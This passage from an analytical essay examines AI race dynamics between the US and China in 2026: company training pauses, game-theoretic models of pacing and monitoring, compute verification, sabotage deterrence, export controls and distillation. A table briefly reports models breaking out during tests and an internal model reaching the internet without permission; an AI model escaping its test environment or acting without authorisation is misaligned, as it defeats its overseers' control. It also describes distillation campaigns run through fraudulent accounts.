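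A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold regular talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement doesn't slow AI development in either country, but it could help each government avoid mistaking an accident in the other country for an attack. The two governments would also need this kind of contact before they could negotiate a limit.

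### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that attributes the delay to a decision to hold the next generation to a higher standard, rather than to an incident. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to make it behave as intended more reliably. Amodei promised a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

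Anthropic used the pause to move dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of a frontier model and stopped releasing new ones to the general public.

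Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause and, nine months later, delayed a model it hadn't promised to delay. The company's February policy didn't require the delay, because competitors were close. So far, its written commitments have been a poor guide to what it does.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models, though safety research can start at once. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it. The wait is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion. UNN cites a November METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is a large effect, but a constant doubling of speed would not be an intelligence explosion.

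If a company completes a better model every 90 days and waits 14 days before using each one for research, it can use each model for 76 days before the successor arrives. If it waits 90 days, it always has to do this research with the previous model. Two weeks is therefore a small delay at today's pace, but it would matter much more if new models came every month.

Amodei proposed that regulators also be able to block a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he didn't name any thresholds. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. Lotz reports that they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

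### Whether rivals gained ground

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Position and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Break-in during a test; signs of Critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models for release; the largest planned run | Smaller runs, tests and product work | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Close rivals; no visible loss |
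| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; outside hacking tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Close rivals; no visible loss |
| OpenAI, restricted access to Astra | Critical hacking ability | General access to its strongest hacking abilities | Release of the rest of the model | Open-ended | Close rivals; little reason to expect a loss |
| OpenAI, September | Internal model reached the internet without permission | Training of its most powerful models | Work on less capable models | Open-ended | Close rivals; Google released several models in the following weeks |
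| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The model's release | Sale of earlier models | Open-ended | As above |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model; new public releases | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks | At or near the front; too early to tell |

No company clearly lost its position because it paused. Google came closest to benefiting from the pauses. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding ability, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the partisan site Freedom Bunker's account of the reaction to Amodei's essay. However, first place on general rankings has changed hands about every seven weeks since 2024, so Google might well have gained as much if nobody had paused.

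OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time in August, so each was at less of a disadvantage. They had no known agreement to do so, but both had just discovered the same kind of failure in their own models. Rivals that build similar systems may run into similar problems at the same time, which can lead them all to slow down a little even when they don't trust each other.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in so close a race. That is true for a single company, whose typical lead is only slightly longer. But even if every American developer had stopped for six weeks while China kept up its pace, the United States would have lost only about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Most American developers didn't stop, so the country probably lost almost nothing.

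The cases therefore show that companies in close competition will sometimes accept a short, partial delay. They are weak evidence about a leader that could take decisive power, because nobody in 2026 thought that six weeks would determine who gained such power. A leader close to that point would have far more to gain by continuing, but also more reason to fear its own AI. All but one of these decisions followed a break-in, a security breach or a warning sign in a particular model, and a leader whose systems seemed to behave well might face no such event.

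### Publicity and protection from competition

Critics doubt the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for the largest developers would let those developers shape regulation and shut out newcomers that can't afford as many lawyers. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI.

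The objection is stronger against a law than against a voluntary delay. A company that stops training while its rivals continue gives them an opportunity instead of keeping them out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies from his proposed law, so most start-ups would not bear its costs. But any start-up that reached the frontier would face a waiting period and mandatory audits before it had the income to pay for them, which would protect the established companies from competition.

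Others think the companies are doing too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of responsible conduct, and that this encourages others to race too. He also considers the example itself inadequate.

The delay could also be good publicity, since a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, following a record sale that raised about $81 billion. But investors usually want new models quickly, and the share price had fallen below the offer price the week before. Whatever the motive, moving more than a hundred skilled people away from capability research is a substantial sacrifice.

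Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. AI companies often postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or disappointing experiments, and only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have been ready in November. In October it agreed to let METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices, so METR may be able to find out. A Chinese developer deciding whether to slow down too would have to rely on an American evaluator's findings.

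## How detection and verification change the length of parity

A company that has agreed to slow down can cheat undetected for a while, because outsiders mostly see the models it releases. Fudenberg and Koh add this problem to their model of two firms that advance at the same agreed pace. A firm's new capabilities now stay hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys them. If one firm secretly starts racing, the other keeps to the agreed pace until the first improved model appears, and then races too. By then the cheating firm has a lead that its rival can't close, because both are moving at top speed.

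Take the earlier example with a hazard of 15 percent a year and a discount rate of 25 percent. If capabilities stay hidden for *L* years, Fudenberg and Koh's formula makes cheating worth

10 − 5e^(−*L*/10)

times a firm's annual profit. With no delay, cheating is worth 5, the same as an open race. With a very long delay, it approaches 10. Pacing is worth 6.7, so the firms can sustain it if the hidden period is no longer than about four years. The limit is much shorter when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

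| Hazard per year | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | none |
| 11 percent | 8 months |
| 12 percent | 17 months |
| 15 percent | 4 years |
| 20 percent or more | any length |

OpenAI had its o3 model for about four months before customers did. In this example, a lag of that length would prevent pacing only if the hazard were below about 10.5 percent. This result is probably too reassuring, because a hidden model in Fudenberg and Koh's version earns nothing, endangers nobody and doesn't help with research. A real company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so its secret lead could grow faster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release.

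A firm may also learn too slowly that its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that this news arrives after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, stopping first is never worthwhile, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster news can backfire when the firms trust each other moderately, because a firm that expects to hear quickly may wait for its rival to stop first, even if both would otherwise have stopped at once. Still faster news can restore the arrangement in which both stop at once by making it safe to stop first.

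### When knowing more calms a race

So far, the firms have been looking for signs of cheating. Information about how capable a rival is can have a very different effect. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding luck. Two states again trade safety for performance, but the better performer doesn't always win. If it is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

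1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a lead of 0.2, the better performer wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and 98 percent when it is 20.

When two states learn how capable they both are, they may find that they are far apart. The weaker state then has little reason to gamble, and the stronger one has room to be careful. But if they find that they are close, each may cut its precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the calming effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, and the dangerous effect is stronger when small leads usually win. In their main example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

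They illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to convince the United States that it could not keep up, but he didn't have the missiles to prove his claim. The United States feared the supposed missile gap and built faster instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The first Soviet satellite, by contrast, was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had treated as a low priority.

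The researchers use South Africa as an example of secrecy preventing a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking its rivals into building their own. The case fits their argument poorly, since South Africa was never close to the superpowers in nuclear technology. The researchers also picked their four cases to illustrate a model, so the cases can't test it. The missile race does show, however, that a false claim to be far ahead can be as provocative as a true claim to be slightly ahead.

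The effect of openness about AI progress depends on what governments believe about small leads. Two governments that learn they are six months apart may relax if they think a six-month lead gives neither power over the other. If they think such a lead is decisive, publishing accurate test scores could make them race harder. Proof that a rival is keeping to an agreed pause is more useful because it removes a reason to race.

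### Two limits on monitoring

Gan calculates how much two rival countries would have to spend to police a pause, and whether they would agree to pay. In his model, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both pause or both develop, each expects half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops and 40 percent if both do. Developing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

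| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly develops | Pauses throughout | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Develops | Develops | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses throughout | Secretly develops | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by developing, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

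Suppose monitors may discover a secret advance. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would leave that country with only 0.6. If *q* is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. A country is better off keeping the agreement if this is below 2.5, which requires *q* to be at least 32 percent.

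The chance of discovering a secret advance in time depends on the *response window*, the period in which discovery still allows an effective response. If monitoring would detect the advance at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of discovering it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 percent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

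Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan sets its cost to each at 27*m*. Since a country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, it won't agree to an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both limits can hold only if the window is at least

0.383/0.056 = 6.89 months

This is the *critical window*. (The sum uses the unrounded value of *m*.)

Even when monitoring deters cheating in this game, it is a weak safeguard. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence leaves a cheating country with a 68 percent chance of success. With the most monitoring both countries would accept, that chance would still be 51 percent. The agreement holds because a country caught cheating loses a great deal, so it depends on both governments weighing the risks and rewards roughly as Gan does. If strategic control were worth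 8 to them instead of 4, the critical window would rise to 8.9 months under the same formulas.

### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower in Gan's main example needs 12 months to catch up with a stopped leader, which is more than 6.89 months. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Under his square-root rule, a secret programme that begins after a year does its own research twice as fast as one that begins on the first day, and it has the same gap to close. The catch-up time falls by less than half, because copying from the leader gets no faster.

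| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff after paying for enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

A race has a value of 1.0. At month 18.9, the catch-up time drops below the critical window. After that, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating exceeds the value of the pause. Outsiders comparing the two countries' best models would see no change during this time.

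If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain the pause until month 31.8 of the planned 36, when too little time is left for a secret programme to catch up before the pause ends. If it costs twice as much, they can't agree even at the start. A slow response also shortens the agreement, which lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a secret programme. Gan also tests a commitment by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5.

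The follower in Gan's main example is probably weaker than China, whose computing power suggests research about twice as fast as he assumes. In the closest case he reports, the follower initially needs 9.1 months to catch up, and the agreement lasts eight months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the original monitoring cost but long enough at half that cost.

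If the two countries are equal in capability as well, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead. How long they can sustain a pause then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. They can't sustain one at all if six months of full-speed progress would be enough, but they can until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. A pause between rivals at parity is therefore especially hard to police, unless they are confident that only a large lead would be decisive.

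All these dates come from payoffs that Gan chose as illustrations, and he says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dates are also sensitive to the catastrophe risks. When he replaces the invented risks with those from his own simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart it, so its threat to do so isn't credible. He also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms, which could restart a race.

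The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of the dates. It appears in every case Gan tests that has a window at all. In his model the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing, so a pause that also limited new chips could last much longer. Such a limit would work less well if companies kept finding ways to do more with the chips they had. Sytsma uses a rate at which better software doubles effective computing power every six months, so the same chips could do 64 times as much after three years.

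### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computers are doing only what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones. The second task is harder, because no number of clean inspections proves that nothing is hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges, along with the conflict between transparency and security. It still concludes that verification may be workable.

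| Method | What it can show | State in 2025 and 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power each country has | Makers keep sales records; Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025 | Smuggling and resale |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips a site contains | Analysts map large sites from satellite images and building permits; no treaty lets foreign inspectors in | Undeclared sites |
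| Power use | Roughly how many chips are running | Large sites are visible from outside; continuous metering needs the owner's consent | Similar readings for permitted and forbidden work |
| Training records | Whether a declared training run produced the declared model | Researchers have tested methods on small models | No information about undeclared runs |

Chips are the natural thing to count, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. But many are already unaccounted for. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The wide range shows how poor the records are. An agreement would need a count of existing chips as well as control over new ones.

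*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and customer records from Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC could help trace the rest. The estimate is a forecast, since nobody has attempted such a search.

Hiding even a small share of computing power could matter. Under Gan's square-root rule, a leader that hid 1.5 percent of its computing power and used all of it for research would progress at about 17 percent of its normal full speed, slightly faster than the follower's research in his main example. The rule may not hold for such a small project, and the project would also have to avoid contact with outside suppliers and researchers. But a pause of several years would give even a slow project time to build a lead.

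Large computing sites are easier to detect by their power use than small ones. A chip of the kind that companies used to train leading models in 2024 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A hundred thousand of them need 140 megawatts, which is hard to conceal, but five thousand need only seven megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory. A government could spread the hundred thousand chips across twenty sites of that size, though slow connections between them would make training harder.

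To check training records, inspectors could ask a developer to save copies of its model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. They would then repeat the training for a random sample of intervals and check whether each result matches the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified a tenth of its intervals, inspectors who repeated 20 of them would have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one false one. But repeating the training requires access to the developer's data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

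People are another source of evidence. A large secret programme needs engineers, managers and builders, any of whom might talk to an inspector or defect. This source becomes less useful once AI systems do the research, as Kokotajlo argued about spies.

None of these methods is enough alone, but a cheat has to evade all of them. If four independent checks each had a 30 percent chance of finding a secret programme within the window, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one found it. In practice the checks aren't independent, since a site that inspectors don't know about escapes both the inspection and the record check.

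### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for using such checks is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, and the group calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligent AI until 2040, ten years later than it would arrive without an agreement.

As Gan summarises the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue development more slowly until 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and then pause for five years. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training runs take place only in audited data centres, and AI research becomes transparent. *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would also tell chip companies and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and would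 send auditors to check compliance.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the delay is meant to give people time to make AI reliably safe, share its benefits and stop a small group from gaining unprecedented power. Plan A would therefore deliberately create a period of parity and maintain it for about a decade.

The plan's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. That comparison is a little unfair to the plan, because joint control of chip factories could slow or stop the growth in computing power that shortens the window. Monitoring would also cost less because inspectors would already have six years of records and experience when the pause began.

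Open research makes secret work stand out and reassures each country that the other has no hidden breakthrough. But it also leaves the two countries nearly equal in knowledge, so a secret project could start at the frontier. The plan probably works best if the missing 1.5 percent of chips can't produce a decisive lead before someone notices. Whether they can depends on how efficiently a small project could use AI systems as researchers, which nobody knows yet.

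Political timing may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. Two governments that had only just started talking about AI incidents in 2026 would have to accept foreign auditors within about three years, and the American government would also have to give up a lead it currently values.

### When transparency is itself dangerous

Even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, a government might keep them out because what they learned could help an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. Often no level of transparency meets both conditions. They find this problem in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviet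 Union's refusal to open its territory under the Baruch Plan fits the same pattern.

This problem is acute for AI. Inspectors would learn where a country's data centres are, how well it protects them and which ones its armed forces use. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run a hospital's software or analyse satellite images of enemy submarines, so an inspector checking a computer for forbidden training may find out that it is analysing those images.

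Gan's game leaves out this danger because his monitoring cost covers only resources. A rough way to include it is to assume that each country loses as much in security as it spends on monitoring. The total cost then doubles, and in his main example the countries can't agree to pause at all.

One reply from supporters of verification is that inspectors could use a sealed device that examines a training record and reports only whether it complies, without showing them the model or the data. Arms-control researchers have worked on similar devices for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Both governments would have to trust the device, though, and neither is likely to trust one that the other built alone.

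Another reply is to limit things that a rival can already see. The strategic arms agreement of 1972 relied on satellites, which could count missile silos without anyone entering the country. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on very large data centres, whose buildings and cooling equipment are visible from above. It would do less to restrict small sites or how the chips are used.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous. That may persuade a government that expects a race to end in catastrophe, but one that considers the danger small has little reason to take the risk. Coe and Vaynman's objection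 is therefore strongest when the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Nuclear weapons weaken the objection somewhat. A country that can retaliate after any attack risks less by revealing its data centres than Iraq risked by revealing its weakness, though it could still lose the data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States can also watch each other's AI projects without consent and threaten to sabotage any that seem close to letting one state dominate the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this threat could deter every state from trying to seize a decisive advantage. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres if those failed.

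Fudenberg and Koh read both this proposal and the AI Futures Project's plan as ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotage. Gan's game lacks this threat, so a country can respond to cheating only by restarting its own programme. Restarting is little use to a follower whose leader has broken away, because the follower has no hope of catching up. If the follower could wreck the leader's data centres, it could respond to cheating without having to catch up.

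Rivals still have to discover a secret push towards superintelligence in time to sabotage it. Suppose that their spies take an average of 12 months to discover one. If the push takes 18 months, they have a 78 percent chance of discovering it before it succeeds. If it takes three months, the chance is only 22 percent. Rivals would therefore be least able to intervene in a fast intelligence explosion, even though that is when they would most want to.

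It may also be hard to decide what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test or a missile deployment is a clear event, but AI capabilities improve gradually, and a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are used to serve customers or to develop more advanced AI. A state may therefore wait too long for certainty or attack a harmless project on suspicion. Covert sabotage might delay the leader by only a few months if it has copies of its models and spare chips elsewhere. The leader is also likely to be better at hacking and at defending its own networks, so the follower may lose less drastic options, such as cyberattacks, before it loses the option of bombing.

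Sabotage could therefore end a period of parity violently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main dangers of a race, because states that believe advanced AI gives its owner a decisive advantage have an incentive to attack before a rival obtains it. They consider this especially plausible when the rival can't convincingly promise not to use the advantage for domination. Even if the belief were wrong, two countries that were both years from such an advantage could go to war over a training run that would have changed little.

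Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing this risk by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities. Remote locations might keep an attack from killing many civilians, but bombing a nuclear power's territory would be an act of war wherever the data centres were. The threat also makes inspection harder to negotiate. An attacker would need the same list of sites that a government would give inspectors, so a state that fears sabotage has a reason to leave some data centres off it.

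## Shared chips, open models and joint projects

Rivals in AI depend on many of the same companies and ideas, which affects how long they stay level even if they never agree to slow down. Most of them use chips from the same few factories, and all of them read the same published research. Some people also propose that rival countries run data centres together or inspect each other's. The table compares the effects of these kinds of sharing.

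| | Follower's speed | Leader's ability to cut others off | Visibility of a sudden push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common suppliers | Higher, as long as they sell to both sides | Strong at first, weaker once the follower has its own factories | Suppliers see large orders early |
| Common knowledge | Higher, especially for a follower far behind | Almost none over published work, some over model outputs and secrets | High while the leader publishes, low once it stops |
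| Joint or inspected facilities | Partners stay close | Depends on who hosts the machines | High inside the facilities, none outside them |

### Suppliers that both sides need

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. As long as these companies sell to everyone, a follower with enough money can buy much the same hardware as the leader, or rent chips from a cloud company. A sudden push would probably require a large order of chips, so suppliers might know about it months before anyone saw a better model.

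A government that controls access to these suppliers can use the same dependence against a rival. The United States can do this even though the factories are abroad, because it claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. It used this authority in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment. But American companies need the Taiwanese factories too, so a war over Taiwan would cut off both the leader and the follower.

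Restricting China's chip supply also tends to weaken the United States' power to restrict it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) argues that export controls gave the United States time, but that smugglers and front companies repeatedly got around them. China also set up a $47.5 billion fund to make its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly delivers 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 (a leading chip of 2023) when running trained models. If China eventually makes enough good chips at home, the United States will lose its ability to cut off the supply and the suppliers' records of what China is buying.

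### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

American policy loosened and then tightened within a year. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI clusters mainly used chips of that generation, according to Dotterrer's essay for the Modern War Institute. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such sales. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. At that limit, China would get half as many of these chips as the United States, though it has only one-sixteenth of American computing power.

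In November 2026 the government restricted the renting of chips in other countries, which earlier rules had mostly left alone. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. By comparison, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the rule also extends licensing for advanced chips to five more countries. They include Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented many of their chips.

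Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the US rule removed the whole quarter, Chinese research would slow by about 13 percent under Gan's square-root rule. In the earlier 30-point example, a follower slowed by that much would need about 13 months to catch up with a stopped leader instead of 12. The effect could be larger if Chinese companies use their rented chips mostly for training and their domestic chips mostly for serving customers.

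The evidence on whether the controls work is hard to interpret. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the controls failed to stop Chinese developers from using these chips, but the developers also found no domestic chip good enough to replace them. The claim doesn't prove smuggling, since the companies could have rented the chips abroad. Critics of the controls can point out that China is only six to eight months behind, and supporters can reply that it might have caught up without the controls, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

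The November rule may do more to show who is using advanced chips than to prolong the American lead. Data centres, chip factories and exporters now have to check who ultimately owns their customers, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These records would help anyone trying to verify an agreement. But they would cover less and less of China's computing power if the rule pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

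### Copying from stronger models

Knowledge is harder to hold back than chips because companies publish papers and release open-weight models, researchers change jobs, and spies steal files. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Amodei admitting, around 2023, that a state would succeed in stealing Anthropic's models if it made this its top priority.

The clearest recent figures concern distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By October it was accusing seven Chinese developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and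 July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators told Claude in each request to write out its reasoning before answering, and that Alibaba then trained its own Qwen models on the results.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". This would fit Gan's inference that a follower like China gets about 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. However, a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. The accusations also come from the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government, and Moonshot has denied building its models this way.

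Other evidence suggests that China does much of its own research. An analysis cited in Dotterrer's essay found that nearly all of the roughly 200 people behind DeepSeek's R1 model had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had never studied anywhere else. China's share of top AI researchers rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. These figures don't refute the agencies, since a company with excellent researchers can still copy, but they make it less likely that Chinese progress would nearly stop if the copying stopped.

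In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data that copiers extracted from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to probe. Without such a switch, the size of any slowdown in Chinese developers' progress could have shown how much they depend on copying. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that the report of the switch relies largely on anonymous sources, and that similar outputs don't prove copying.

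If copiers can switch between models so easily, the least protected of the leading models determines how fast capabilities leak. A company that protects its own model also loses sales. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Anthropic expects the contest with copiers to continue indefinitely and has asked other developers to tighten their defences.

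The surest defence against distillation is not to offer the model to customers. If a leader stopped releasing models, rivals might notice, but they couldn't tell whether it had pulled far ahead, run into trouble or paused.

### What a leader gains by cutting off a follower

Gan compares the effects of slowing the follower's own research, as chip controls do, and slowing diffusion, as better security does. In his simpler model, in which research speeds stay constant, a small percentage cut in the follower's own research adds the same percentage of the calendar lag to the catch-up time. A small cut in the rate of diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10 percent cut has roughly these effects:

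| Follower's calendar lag | Added by cutting its own research | Added by cutting diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 8 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |

If the follower is four months behind but needs a year to catch up, it must be copying a great deal, so security helps the leader more. If it is eight months behind, it is doing more of its own research, so chip controls help more. Estimates of China's lag cover most of this range, so they don't show which policy is better.

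Larger cuts give the leader more time. In the 30-point example, halving either the follower's own research or its rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.5. In Gan's fuller model, where the follower's own research speeds up while the leader waits, halving diffusion gains the leader only about three months. If the leader spends those extra months on safety research as well, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 18 percent.

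All of this assumes that the leader stops. If it continues at five points a month and the follower copies at half the old rate, the gap grows from 30 points to about 47 after a year and eventually approaches 60, while the lag approaches 12 months instead of six. The policy that would let a careful leader pause for longer would therefore also help an ambitious one extend its lead. The follower can't easily tell which kind of leader it faces, so export controls intended to allow time for safety work can look exactly like an attempt to gain a decisive advantage. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has already threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

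### If every company published everything

Gan also considers the opposite policy. In his model, three competing companies normally keep their discoveries private. He shows that if they all published every capability finding immediately, they would slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly.

Suppose one of three competing companies could do extra research that would bring its completion date forward by three months. If it keeps the results private, it gains all three months and a better chance of winning the commercial prize. If all research is public, the three companies advance together at a speed that depends on their average effort, so the same work brings everyone's date forward by one month. The added danger is the same in both cases, but when research is public the company gains a third as much time and no advantage over its competitors.

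If the prize no longer rewarded speed but research stayed private, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 12 percent. Full publication would lower it to 6 percent, the same as under Gan's common rule. The companies would remain level and have no reason to hurry.

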